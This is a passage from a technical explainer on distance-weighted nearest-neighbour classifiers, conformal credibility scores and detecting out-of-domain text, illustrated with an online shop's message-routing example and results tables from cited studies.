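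The shop would embed its training texts once and store the results. For 50,000 movie reviews, embeddings of two numbers each would take up 100,000 stored numbers. Typical transformer embeddings of 768 numbers each would take up about 38 million, which an ordinary computer can still handle.

Each prediction also requires computing the distance to every stored text, so prediction time grows in proportion to the size of the training set. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) describes a kernel classifier whose prediction time grows more slowly than that after some preprocessing. It uses kernels that are zero beyond a set distance. A text farther than that from every stored text gets no votes, and the formula for its probabilities becomes zero divided by zero, so a warning flag that uses such a kernel has to handle this case.

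Wang and Sabuncu shrink the stored set instead, by grouping each class's training images and keeping only the group centres. Even with one centre per class, the error rate stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the full vote in all ten combinations of five image collections and two networks. Using centres speeds up classification but may be less suitable for flagging, because a rare but legitimate kind of complaint may lie close to a few stored texts and far from any centre. A flag based on distance to the centres could then wrongly mark it as a foreign message.

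### Accuracy and calibration

Card and colleagues compared DWACs with softmax models of equal size on nine datasets, averaging over five random splits of the training data. Four of the datasets contain text: IMDB movie reviews (positive or negative), Amazon reviews of beauty products (one to five stars), question titles from the programming site Stack Overflow (20 subjects), and sentences labelled as subjective or objective. Covertype, which is not text, asks for the type of forest on a plot of land, given 54 measurements. The table also gives the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the predictions came true. (This sense of calibration has nothing to do with the calibration set.)

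| Dataset | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, DWAC | Calibration error, softmax | Calibration error, DWAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDB | 90.5% | 90.4% | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Amazon | 74.0% | 73.8% | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Stack Overflow | 86.9% | 86.6% | 0.9 points | 1.0 points |
| Subjectivity | 94.8% | 94.6% | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Covertype | 77.4% | 76.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |

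The DWAC was slightly less accurate on all nine datasets. If the two designs were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 512, so the vote probably does reduce accuracy slightly, typically by one to three correct answers in a thousand. Card and colleagues call the accuracies indistinguishable except on Covertype, where the loss of 1.4 points is several times larger than the variation between splits. Their description is fair for each text dataset taken alone.

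Neither classifier is consistently better calibrated on text. The DWAC did better on IMDB and Amazon and worse on the other two datasets, but only the Amazon difference clearly exceeds the variation between splits. Wang and Sabuncu found much larger effects on images, in both directions. With one of their networks, the vote cut the calibration error on bird species from 20.2 to 3.3 points but raised it from 15.4 to 17.7 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They saw the improvement mostly on small and medium-sized datasets with finely divided classes. All these figures are for in-domain test data.

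### The nearest texts as an explanation

A DWAC's prediction is a sum over training texts, so a user can list the texts that contributed most and their weights. Card and colleagues give two examples from Stack Overflow. For the title "drupal 6 dynamic menu item", the three nearest training titles all concern Drupal, a program for building websites, and each has a weight of 0.994, which corresponds to a distance of only 0.08. For "save data from editable division", whose correct label is Ajax, the nearest titles have weights of 0.214, 0.133 and 0.130, and their labels are Matlab, Apache and Excel. The low weights and the disagreement among the labels are both reasons to be sceptical of the prediction.

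The Drupal example also shows what the embedding leaves out. One of the three neighbours is about changing a user's role, which has little to do with menus. The titles are embedded very close together because they share the name Drupal, and little else about them matters for this task. A complaint about the price of a Drupal course might well be embedded in the same place, with equally high weights.

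A short list of neighbours only approximates the full vote. Card and colleagues found that the ten nearest texts alone gave the same label as the full vote for 99 per cent of the subjectivity sentences, 98 per cent of the IMDB reviews, 90 per cent of the Amazon reviews and 85 per cent of the Stack Overflow titles. For about one Stack Overflow title in seven, then, a user who saw the ten nearest titles would see evidence for a different label from the classifier's. Even the hundred nearest matched the full vote only 89 per cent of the time. The labels can differ because many moderately distant texts can outweigh a few close ones. Ten texts at a distance of 1 have a combined weight of 3.7, while 800 texts at a distance of 2 have a combined weight of 14.7.

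A developer can use the same arithmetic to calculate how a prediction would change without a particular training text. In the four-text example, removing the nearest billing complaint lowers the probability of billing from 75 to 49 per cent. Wang and Sabuncu call the resulting change in the loss the support influence and use it to find stored examples that lead to mistakes. The calculation is exact for the vote, but removing the example's effect on the embeddings would require retraining.

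For the same reason, the list of neighbours explains only the last step. It shows which texts the network placed near the new one, but not why. Card and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they did not test whether the lists help people judge predictions. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) offer some encouraging evidence in *PROTOTEX*, where explanations built from similar training examples helped non-experts recognise propaganda in online news.

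### Similar designs with transformer encoders

Most text classifiers now use transformers, large networks trained on huge amounts of text and then adapted to a task. In principle, a DWAC can use a transformer as its encoder, since the vote requires only an embedding. Several later systems combine transformers with stored training texts, but they change the vote, the training or both.

*KNN-BERT* (2021) is fairly close to the original. It classifies a text by its nearest training texts in the embeddings of BERT, a widely used transformer, and trains the network to cluster texts of the same class. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020), Rajani, Krause and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged and use the nearest neighbours only when the network's confidence is low. They also used the neighbours to find mislabelled training examples.

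*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) introduces NUQ, which applies the Nadaraya-Watson formula to a trained classifier. For text, this was ELECTRA, a transformer with 110 million parameters. NUQ takes a vote among the nearest training examples and adds an uncertainty term that grows where examples are sparse, so it keeps the distance information that a DWAC's probabilities lose. When the classifier had very little training data, rejecting texts by this measure worked as well as or better than rejecting them by softmax probability on three text tasks. With more data, the advantage was small. Because the vote is added after training, it can disagree with the classifier it is meant to explain, though on CIFAR-100 images the two gave the same label 97.5 per cent of the time.

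Other systems replace the stored texts with prototypes, a small number of learned points that each stand for a cluster of training texts. Das and colleagues used 20 prototypes with the transformer BART to detect propaganda in 21,230 sentences from news articles. Their classifier computes the distance from a new sentence to each prototype and passes the distances to a softmax layer. The explanation consists of the training sentences nearest to the most influential prototypes. The classifier's F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.75, the same as that of BART with a standard output layer. A nearest-neighbour classifier with the same encoder scored 0.67, so the near-equal accuracy that Card and colleagues found with a small encoder may not hold for a large one. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to text generation, tracing each predicted word to a few active prototypes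 and the training examples around them.

A different route is to keep the softmax and build distance into it. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, trains a small convolutional network on top of a frozen language model and replaces the softmax's fixed base e and plain scores zₖ with

(2 + q)^(d·zₖ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes

Starting from the nearest training text, q counts how many in a row have the predicted label and were themselves classified correctly. The factor d is the share of calibration texts that are further from their nearest training text than the new text is from its own. This share is computed for each class, and the lowest is used. The factor is therefore very similar to a conformal p-value. The ordinary softmax turns the shop's scores of 3, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 84, 11 and 4 per cent. When d is included,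 the probabilities still reflect distance after the division. With q = 0, they are 73, 18 and 9 per cent for d = 1, and 37, 32 and 30 per cent for d = 0.1. If the new text is further out than every calibration text, d is zero and each class gets a third.

Schmaltz tested the method on Phi-3.5, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, using movie reviews for training. The system accepted a prediction only if it fell in a region where the calibration data support 95 per cent accuracy. It accepted about 68 per cent of new movie reviews and was right on 99 per cent of those. It accepted fewer than 2 per cent of short social media posts, leaving the rest to be classified some other way. A comparable network with an ordinary softmax and a 95 per cent threshold accepted about 10 per cent of the posts but was right on only 85 per cent of those, making errors that the stricter system avoided.

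## How the choice of strangeness score decides what is flagged

The limit on false alarms holds for any nonconformity score, so it doesn't help a developer choose one. Scores based on class probabilities mostly flag ambiguous texts. Scores based on distance can also flag texts unlike anything in the training data, if the network embeds those texts far from the training texts.

### Probability and total weight

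Suppose the shop has stored only one complaint (label A) and one order (label B). It then receives a job application, at a distance of 3 from the complaint and 3.5 from the order. In the DWAC vote, the complaint gets a weight of exp(−9), or about 0.000123, and the order gets exp(−12.25), or about 0.000005.

The simplest nonconformity score is the negative of the class probability. Dividing 0.000123 by the sum of the two weights gives A a probability of 96 per cent, about what a clear complaint would get. The score that Card and colleagues propose for DWACs leaves out the division:

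s(x, k) = −Σ exp(−dᵢ²) over training texts with label k

For label A, the score is −0.000123. A text with the same embedding as the stored complaint would score −1, so the application has almost no support for that label.

The two scores can lead to very different credibilities. Suppose the shop has 99 calibration texts, and the correct label has a probability of 96 per cent or less for 60 of them. The probability score gives label A a p-value of (1 + 60)/100 = 0.61, so the application looks quite ordinary. If all 99 texts have a total weight above 0.000123 for their correct label, the unnormalised score gives a p-value of 1/100 = 0.01, and a threshold of 0.05 would flag the application. Moving the application further away widens the gap. At distances of 6 and 7, label A would have a probability above 99.999 per cent, and the credibility based on the probability score would rise.

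The next table adds two messages that do concern the shop.

| Message | Distance to A | Distance to B | Probability of A | Total weight for A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear complaint | 0.5 | 2.0 | 98% | 0.779 |
| Complaint and order in one | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.368 |
| Job application | 3.0 | 3.5 | 96% | 0.000123 |

The probability score rates the mixed message as the strangest of the three and the application as almost as ordinary as the clear complaint. The application is by far the strangest when scored by total weight, while the mixed message differs little from the clear complaint. The probability score is therefore the better choice here for a shop that wants to catch likely mistakes, and total weight is better for catching foreign messages.

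The total weight is a rough estimate, up to a constant, of p(x, y), which is how often a text like this occurs together with this label. Dividing it by the combined weight for all labels gives an estimate of p(y | x), which no longer depends on how common such texts are. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) instead builds prediction sets from p(x | y), which measures how common the text is among texts with that label. These sets are empty over most of the input space and contain several labels where an input fits several classes.

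The difference between p(x, y) and p(x | y) matters for rare classes. If the shop has stored 4,000 delivery complaints and 200 about faulty goods, and both classes are equally spread out, an ordinary delivery complaint gets about 20 times as much total weight as an ordinary complaint about faulty goods. The rare class then gets most of the false alarms. Calibrating each class separately removes this disadvantage. *CONFINE* (Huang, Lala and Jha, 2024) tested this with a nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10 images. Four of the ten classes reached the target coverage with one shared calibration set, and all ten did with separate calibration.

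### Why a probability score may never raise a flag

With two classes, credibility based on the probability score has a lower limit. A new text's predicted label always has a probability of at least 50 per cent. When the classifier gets a calibration text wrong, that text's correct label has a probability of at most 50 per cent, so the text counts as at least as strange as the new one. If the classifier misclassifies m of the n calibration texts, credibility therefore cannot fall below (1 + m)/(n + 1).

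Card and colleagues' softmax classifier for movie reviews was 90.5 per cent accurate on test data. If it made mistakes equally often on its calibration set, no text could have a credibility below about 0.095. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore never flag a text, even one that was not a movie review. The limit is less strict with more than two classes, because the highest probability can then be below 50 per cent. The limit does not apply when total weight is used as the score, because a new text can have a lower total weight than every calibration text.

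Even when a probability score does flag a prediction, the cause may only be that a known class has few training examples, as *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) points out.

### Agreement among neighbours across layers

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) bases its score on the labels of nearby training examples. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers that can serve as an embedding. The method takes an already trained network and works as follows.

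1. Run the training examples through the network and store the output of every layer.
2. For a new input, find the k training examples with the most similar output at each layer. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75.
3. For each candidate label, count the neighbours in all layers that have a different label. This count is the nonconformity score.
4. Compare the count with those of the calibration examples to obtain a p-value.

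With four layers there are 300 neighbours. If 290 of them are complaints, the score for "complaint" is 10. If only 120 are complaints, the score is 180, and credibility will probably be low.

The count ignores how far away the neighbours are. Every input has 75 nearest neighbours, even if all are distant. For the job application, with k = 1 and a single layer, the nearest stored text is the complaint, so the score for A is zero and credibility is 100 per cent. The method can therefore flag a foreign input only if its neighbours have conflicting labels, either within a layer or between layers. Such conflicts are more likely with several layers, because early layers may preserve features that later ones discard.

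In Papernot and McDaniel's tests on images, foreign inputs usually had conflicting neighbours. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier on pictures of letters, and a house-number classifier on pictures of animals and objects from CIFAR-10. They also rotated each classifier's own test images by 45 degrees.

| Classifier | Foreign input | Average credibility | Average softmax probability |
|---|---|---:|---:|
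| Handwritten digits | Letters | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

The last two columns are on different scales, so the lower credibility does not prove that the method detects more. The softmax probability was almost always above 80 per cent on ordinary test images, so an average of 33 per cent is also unusually low. A fair comparison would fix the same false-alarm rate for both measures and count the foreign images each one flagged.

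Papernot and McDaniel also considered an attacker who knows how the method works. They altered images slightly so that the first layer's output resembled that of an image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6 per cent of the handwritten digits and 70.0 per cent of the house numbers, although the successful changes often made the image look ambiguous to people too. An attacker can therefore defeat a score based on neighbours by moving an input close to training examples of the wrong class.

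Storing every layer also takes a lot of memory. When Huang and colleagues tried the method on six datasets, it ran out of memory on five, including both text datasets. On the sixth, a dataset for diagnosing Covid-19 from wearable sensors, it reduced accuracy from 98.1 per cent to at most 96.4 per cent.

Their own system, CONFINE, uses one layer and divides the average distance to the k nearest examples with the candidate label by the average distance to the k nearest examples with other labels. A ratio well below one means the label fits. For a correctly classified image of fat tissue, the nearest examples with the right label were around 0.03 away, the nearest with other labels were more than 0.2 away, and credibility was 0.77. For a misclassified image from the same collection, both groups were about 0.12 to 0.17 away, and credibility was 0.045. Huang and colleagues suggest that the training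 data lacked the variety needed to classify this image, but the image could also have been familiar and ambiguous, because the ratio is close to one whenever both groups are about equally far away. In the shop's example, the ratio for A is 0.25 for the clear complaint, 1 for the mixed message and 0.86 for the application, so the score marks both harder messages as strange without distinguishing between them.

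### How the total weight performed on foreign data

Card and colleagues compared a DWAC with a softmax model on three kinds of out-of-domain data. The DWAC's strangeness score was based on the total weight, and the softmax model's on the negated probability. On in-domain data, average credibility is about 0.5.

They first trained both models on Fashion MNIST, 60,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and tested them on handwritten digits in the same format. Both models assigned low credibility to the vast majority of digits, but the DWAC's values were noticeably closer to zero. The softmax model's credibility scores were therefore a useful warning even without a distance-based score.

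The next test took models trained on CIFAR-10 and ran them on pictures from Tiny Images, a much larger collection. In their main text, Card and colleagues report a result similar to the one for digits, but in their supplement they describe the credibility values of the two models as "quite similar". The DWAC's advantage here was therefore small at best. The test may also have been poor, since the creators of CIFAR-10 took its pictures from Tiny Images.

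The largest difference came from Covertype, a dataset of forest types. Card and colleagues removed one of its seven classes, Krummholz, trained both models on the other six, and used them to classify the Krummholz plots. Both models assigned almost all of these plots to spruce/fir, the second most common class. The softmax model's average credibility was 0.9, so the unseen class looked more typical than ordinary data. The DWAC's average was 0.2. Krummholz is stunted forest found near the tree line, and one plausible explanation is that its high elevation made it look like an extreme case of spruce/fir. An extreme case lies far from the boundary between classes, which raises its softmax probability, but also far from most training examples, which lowers its total weight in the DWAC.

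An average credibility of 0.2 does not show how many plots a flag would catch. A flag set at 0.05 would catch none of them if every plot had a credibility of exactly 0.2, but 80 per cent if four-fifths had a credibility near zero and the rest near one.

The comparison also changed both the model and the score. Card and colleagues do not report how a DWAC with a probability score did on the foreign data, so we cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the training. On Fashion MNIST's own test images, the two models gave indistinguishable results when both used probability, which suggests that the score matters more. All three tests used images or tables of measurements, so they are only indirect evidence for flagging a text classifier's predictions.

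### The price on familiar data

Card and colleagues compared the total weight with the other score on Fashion MNIST's test images, at error levels from 0 to 20 per cent. Coverage was about the same under both scores. The total weight produced slightly more prediction sets with several labels and slightly more empty ones.

Multiple labels are purely a loss, because they tell the user less about the image. Empty sets are false alarms, but they have some benefit because they count towards an overall error rate that is nearly fixed, so more empty sets mean fewer errors that the user cannot see. In an extreme example from Card and colleagues, the error level is 20 per cent and 20 per cent of the sets are empty. The empty sets then account for nearly all the expected errors, so most of the remaining predictions must be correct.

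A score that responds strongly to unfamiliar data can also lose more coverage when the data shift. Huang and colleagues observed this on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images whose training and test images come from different patients. Coverage fell well below the target when the score used the layer just before the final classification step, but stayed close to the target for most error levels when it used the softmax outputs. Coverage recovered when they shuffled the images so that the same patients appeared in both sets.

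The images were not exchangeable whichever layer was used, but the softmax outputs changed less from one set of patients to the next. This is a more accurate description than Huang and colleagues' conclusion that exchangeability depends on the choice of layer. A developer who wants stable coverage across patients may prefer a score that changes little, but detecting a change in the patients requires a score that responds to it.

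### The embedding has to keep unfamiliar texts apart

The total weight reveals an unfamiliar input only if the network embeds that input far from the training examples, which training to separate the known classes does not ensure.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a strict version of this for an idealised network trained on a single domain. They divide each input x into two independent parts. The class features help to predict the label y, while the domain features are the same throughout the training data. They assume that training chooses the embedding z to minimise

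I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where I measures how much information one quantity carries about another, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises the embedding for everything it retains about the input, and the second rewards it for information about the label. Domain features increase the penalty and earn no reward, so the best embedding leaves them out entirely. Distances between embeddings then carry no information about the domain. In the shop's case, every training text is a message from a customer, so nothing that marks a text as a customer's message helps to choose between billing, delivery and faulty goods.

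Real networks only approximate this, and their training rarely includes such an explicit penalty. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some domain information may remain. Their experiments suggest that a good deal does, but that fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained network on a new task) removes much of it.

Yang and colleagues used DINOv2, a network pretrained on a wide variety of images, and measured each new image's distance to its nearest training images. They set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that also passed, averaged over ten narrow collections such as satellite photographs, playing cards and tissue samples. The foreign images came from other domains, and the unseen classes were the third of each collection's classes that they left out of training.

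| Embedding used to measure distance | Foreign images that passed | Images of unseen classes that passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| DINOv2 before fine-tuning | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| DINOv2 after fine-tuning | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| Both, one after the other | 3.2% | 65.2% |

Fine-tuning made the distance much worse at detecting foreign images and somewhat better at detecting unseen classes. It discarded features that identify the domain but sharpened those that separate the classes within it. Most images of unseen classes still went unflagged.

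The last row shows Yang and colleagues' remedy. They first reject any image that lies too far from the training images in the original embedding, setting the threshold so that 99 per cent of the training images pass. They then score the rest by distance in the fine-tuned embedding. The filter works badly when the training data contain outliers, which raise the threshold. On a collection of rock photographs that included a marble countertop, 52.5 per cent of foreign images still passed when they combined the filter with a differently trained network. Lowering the threshold so that 98 per cent of training images passed reduced this to 27.9 per cent but caused more false alarms.

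### When distance fails

A distance score can fail because the embedding lacks the necessary information or because irrelevant information affects the score too much. Li and colleagues tried to measure both effects in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. To estimate the best possible result, they trained a linear classifier on embeddings of both familiar and foreign images, although a real detector would not have the foreign ones to train on. Even this classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from a difficult set of images of other classes. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any score based on the same embedding. That claim is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might do better, but the error is still a useful indication of how much information is missing.

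They then examined the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the centre of the nearest class, relative to the spread of the training data in each direction. Using only the directions that best separated the foreign images raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one foreign collection worsened detection of others, so a developer who does not know what kind of foreign input will arrive cannot choose the directions in advance. The same problem affects a DWAC, whose distance treats every direction in the embedding equally.

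Performance improved only slowly as networks got larger. Li and colleagues attribute more than 5 points of AUROC error in even the largest DINOv2 model to missing information.

Pretrained embeddings can also retain too much information about the domain. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) used them to find unusual events in surveillance video by comparing each frame with frames of normal activity. The distance to the nearest normal frame had an AUROC of 0.707 within one dataset, but only 0.505, close to chance, when the normal frames came from a different dataset. The AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance fell similarly, from 0.704 to 0.497. Since two quite different distances both failed, the likely cause is the embeddings, which mostly represented the appearance of each scene. A new camera made every frame look strange, so distance could no longer pick out the unusual events.

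Results can even vary between alterations of the same data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested the Mahalanobis distance on recordings of brain activity. The distance detected changes to the sampling rate, channel order and reference electrode better than scores based on the network's predictions did. It did worse than chance at detecting a high-pass filter, which removes slow fluctuations, meaning that the filtered recordings tended to lie closer to the training data than ordinary ones did.

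How tightly the network groups each class seems to matter too. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a training method that pulls each class into a tight cluster, makes foreign inputs harder to detect. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a related effect in networks trained on a single domain, whose embeddings come to vary in far fewer directions. A DWAC's training also rewards moving texts with the same label closer together, so it may have the same weakness, although neither paper tested a DWAC.

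### Matching the score to the purpose

The most extensive comparison suggests that no score is best for every purpose or every network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, ranked about twenty scores on four image datasets, using a convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer. For finding ordinary mistakes on familiar images, scores based on class probabilities were best with both networks.

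For images very unlike the training data, the best scores depended on the network. With the convolutional network, they used neighbours, typical class members or the distance to the boundary between classes. With the transformer, scores based on typical class members did less well, and the most consistent scores used gradients (how strongly the network's parameters would respond to the input) or how accurately a few main directions of the training data could reconstruct the embedding. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the embedding matters more than the scoring rule. The DWAC's results with small networks may therefore not carry over to fine-tuned transformers.

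They also found that distance to typical class members worked well where the convolutional network had formed tight clusters. This does not necessarily contradict the finding about CenterLoss, because they compared different scores on the same network. A distance score can be the best of those even if tight clusters make detection harder for every score.

Adding scores together gives uneven results. Li and colleagues added a distance score to a softmax score and improved the detection of texture photographs for some networks, but found no clear advantage on two other foreign collections. Two separate flags are easier to interpret. If the shop sets each flag's false-alarm rate to at most 2.5 per cent, no more than 5 per cent of ordinary messages can trigger either one. Staff can also see which flag was triggered. A low total weight suggests a foreign message, while a low probability for the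 predicted label suggests that the message could belong to more than one team.

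## How well the flags work on text from another source

A researcher could easily test DWAC credibility directly on text from another source by training the classifier on one source, calibrating it on held-out texts from that source, and counting how many texts from a second source it flags. Card and colleagues ran tests of this kind on images and tables, but they used their four text collections only for in-domain tests. A search found no such test on text. The evidence therefore comes from related methods, and most of it dates from 2018 to 2023. These results show how certain scores behaved with the models of the time, and current models could give quite different numbers.

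### Credibility on familiar text

Giovannotti and Gammerman (2021), in *Transformer-based Conformal Predictors for Paraphrase Detection*, computed conformal p-values for BERT on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They used 5,801 sentence pairs from news websites and set aside a tenth of the training pairs, about 370, for calibration. Nonconformity scores based on the softmax probability and on the raw class score gave almost identical results.

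The prediction sets missed the true label about as often as the chosen error level allowed, so the familiar pairs behaved as if exchangeable. But at an error level of 50 per cent, the sets missed the true label for 94 per cent of the pairs that differ in meaning and only 27 per cent of the paraphrases, which are more common in the data. At 55 per cent and above, no set contained the label "different". Calibrating each label separately brought both error rates into line with the target but made the sets slightly less precise, as the average p-value of the wrong label rose from 0.115 to 0.135.

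Giovannotti and Gammerman also list four sentence pairs that BERT misclassified with low credibility, between 0.205 and 0.214. In one pair, both sentences report that a bomb went off before the bomb squad arrived, but only one mentions that it killed a man. The annotators labelled the pair "different" and BERT predicted "same". As Giovannotti and Gammerman suggest, low credibility could help developers find disputable labels. However, four selected examples do not give a detection rate, and a flag with a threshold of 0.05 would have missed all of them.

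That threshold might never have flagged anything, because a probability score with two classes puts a lower limit on credibility. BERT was 82 per cent accurate on the test pairs. If it was equally accurate on the calibration pairs, credibility could not fall below about 0.18, even for a pair of sentences on an unrelated subject.

Among true paraphrases, credibility also rose with the share of words the two sentences had in common, which is a fairly superficial feature. The sentences in a pair share about 70 per cent of their words on average. A collection of looser paraphrases would probably receive lower credibility simply because fewer words overlap, whether or not BERT classified them correctly.

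### Classifiers that consult stored examples, 2018 to 2022

Several other classifiers, like a DWAC, compare each new text with stored training texts. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours to text. They trained two kinds of network on six tasks, including sentiment, question topics and the relation between two sentences, then replaced the softmax with a vote among the 75 nearest training texts at each layer. The vote was at most 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the softmax, and in three of the eleven comparisons it was slightly more accurate.

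Wallace and colleagues measure support for a prediction by conformity, the share of neighbours across all layers that belong to the predicted class. They used the raw share, without ranking it against a calibration set. They describe conformity as suitable for out-of-domain inputs, but they used it to explain predictions, by deleting one word at a time and recording how far it fell. To test whether the method takes context into account, they inserted "terribly" before words of praise in 66 positive reviews, giving phrases such as "terribly impressive", and ranked the words of each review from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.7 with the softmax probability, nearly the most negative, and 7.9 with conformity, so the word's usual meaning had much less influence on conformity.

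The neighbours reflected the same shortcuts as the classifier's predictions. In the SNLI sentence pairs, certain words predict the label because of how the annotators wrote the sentences; "nobody", for example, is typical of contradictions. When Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in contradictions by their effect on conformity, "nobody" came first every time it appeared. A text from another source containing such a word could therefore have many agreeing neighbours and go unflagged. They did not test this, but it follows because the network has learned to place texts with the same telltale word close together.

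*ProtoAttend* (Arık and Pfister, 2019), like a DWAC, trains a network to classify a new example by comparing it with stored ones. The network learns how much weight to give each stored example instead of using a fixed function of distance. Its confidence is the share of the weight on examples with the predicted label. The weights always add up to one, so this confidence, like a DWAC's class probability, can stay high for a text unlike any stored example.

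Arık and Pfister's only text test used DBPedia, a set of short encyclopedia descriptions in 14 classes such as athlete, plant and film. Their network was 98.20 per cent accurate, against 98.25 per cent for the same encoder with an ordinary output layer. When it declined to classify the least certain 3 per cent of texts, the error rate on the rest was 0.91 per cent. Assuming the error rate started at the 1.80 per cent in the main results, this removed about half the errors, and nearly one in three of the declined predictions was wrong. That is a good result for a flag, but it applies only to familiar text, since they tested foreign inputs only with images.

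Arık and Pfister also found that shorter explanations made confidence less useful. In the standard version, the 225 most influential training texts typically accounted for 95 per cent of a decision. A variant that sets most weights to exactly zero needed only four, which a person could easily read, but was half a percentage point less accurate. With so few texts contributing, confidence also takes fewer distinct values, so the system is less able to trade coverage for accuracy. Arık and Pfister therefore recommend the standard version for deciding when to abstain.

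### Accepting a text only if similar texts were classified correctly

Schmaltz and Rasooly (2022) tested their method on text from another source in *Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations*. They trained a BERT-based classifier to separate positive from negative texts. For each new text, they counted its supporting neighbours, up to 25, and measured its distance to the nearest training text. They then grouped it with calibration texts that had the same count and a similar distance. Schmaltz later built the same count into his replacement for the softmax.

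The decision depends on how often the classifier was right within that group. The method adds the new text to the group twice, once as a correct prediction and once as a mistake, and computes the share of correct predictions each time. It accepts the prediction only if the lower share is at least 90 per cent. If the classifier got 48 of the group's 49 calibration texts right, the lower share is 48/50, or 96 per cent, and the method accepts the prediction. If the group holds only five texts, all classified correctly, the lower share is 5/6, or 83 per cent, so the method rejects the prediction because there are too few comparable texts, even though the classifier got them all right.

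Schmaltz and Rasooly compared this with conformal methods that accept a prediction when the prediction set contains a single label. They used 488 in-domain texts and 4,750 texts from another domain.

| Method | In-domain: accepted | In-domain: accuracy of accepted | Shifted: accepted | Shifted: accuracy of accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accept every prediction | 100% | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Conformal sets based on class probabilities | 92% | 96% | 61% | 86% |
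| Conformal sets that give nearby calibration texts more weight | 88% | 95% | 28% | 94% |
| Groups based on neighbours and distance | 76% | 94% | 29% | 95% |

On the shifted texts, the conformal sets based on probabilities fell short of Schmaltz and Rasooly's 90 per cent target. The two methods that use neighbours exceeded it, but accepted fewer than a third of the texts. Out of every 100 shifted texts, the grouping method accepted the predictions for 29, of which one or two were wrong. It rejected the other 71, of which about 20 were wrong and 51 were correct. It therefore caught more than nine in ten of the errors, but most of the predictions it flagged were correct.

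On in-domain texts, the grouping method rejected about a quarter of the texts and gained about one percentage point of accuracy, a difference of only a few texts on a test set of this size. Across the tasks, nearly all the predictions it accepted had the maximum count of 25, so a developer might get much of the benefit by simply accepting a text only when all 25 neighbours agree and were classified correctly.

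On a harder task, labelling individual words in a shifted grammar dataset, the grouping method refused almost every word. The rarer class made up 7 per cent of words, and the classifier was right on only 27 per cent of these, compared with 93 per cent of all words. Conformal sets based on probabilities accepted 83 per cent of words but raised accuracy on the rarer class only to 34 per cent. The grouping method raised it to 92 per cent, but accepted 5 per cent of all words and hardly any from the rarer class.

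None of these figures measures credibility. An empty prediction set would indicate low credibility, but Schmaltz and Rasooly always included the predicted label, so no set could be empty. Their conformal methods could reject a text only because a second label also seemed plausible.

### A new topic compared with a new source

Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, compared eight scores for detecting text from another source. They used RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, and trained it five times for each task. The table gives the AUROC of two of the scores, the softmax probability and the distance from a text's embedding to its nearest neighbours in the training data. The second and fourth rows are averages over six pairs of collections.

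| What changed | Training texts | Foreign texts | Softmax probability | Neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Topic | News headlines on seven subjects | Headlines from the same outlet on ten other subjects | 74.2% | 80.1% |
| Topic | Newsgroup posts on one broad subject | Posts on another broad subject | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| Source | News headlines on seven subjects | Tweets on similar subjects | 74.8% | 92.9% |
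| Source | Reviews labelled by sentiment | Reviews from another collection | 81.9% | 92.3% |
| Language | News headlines on seven subjects | Texts in nine other languages | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Word order | News headlines on seven subjects | Random words from headlines on the same subjects | 59.0% | 67.6% |

The headline classifier offers the clearest comparison because it was tested on both new topics and a new source, tweets, with the same embeddings. Softmax probability detected both changes about equally well. Using distance instead improved the AUROC by 6 points for new topics and by 18 for tweets. The reviews and newsgroups show the same pattern, with gains of about 10 points for a new source and 4 for a new topic. One likely reason is that a tweet about sport contains the words that identify sport, so the classifier gives that label a high probability, but the tweet's style still puts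 its embedding some distance from that of any headline.

Some new topics are much harder to flag than others. Even the softmax probability separates posts about politics from posts about computers well. Headlines on unseen subjects are much harder to tell from familiar ones when they come from the same outlet. A softmax threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar headlines also accepted 82 per cent of those on unseen subjects. The online shop would face this harder kind of change if its customers started writing about a data leak, since they would write in the same style and use much of the same vocabulary.

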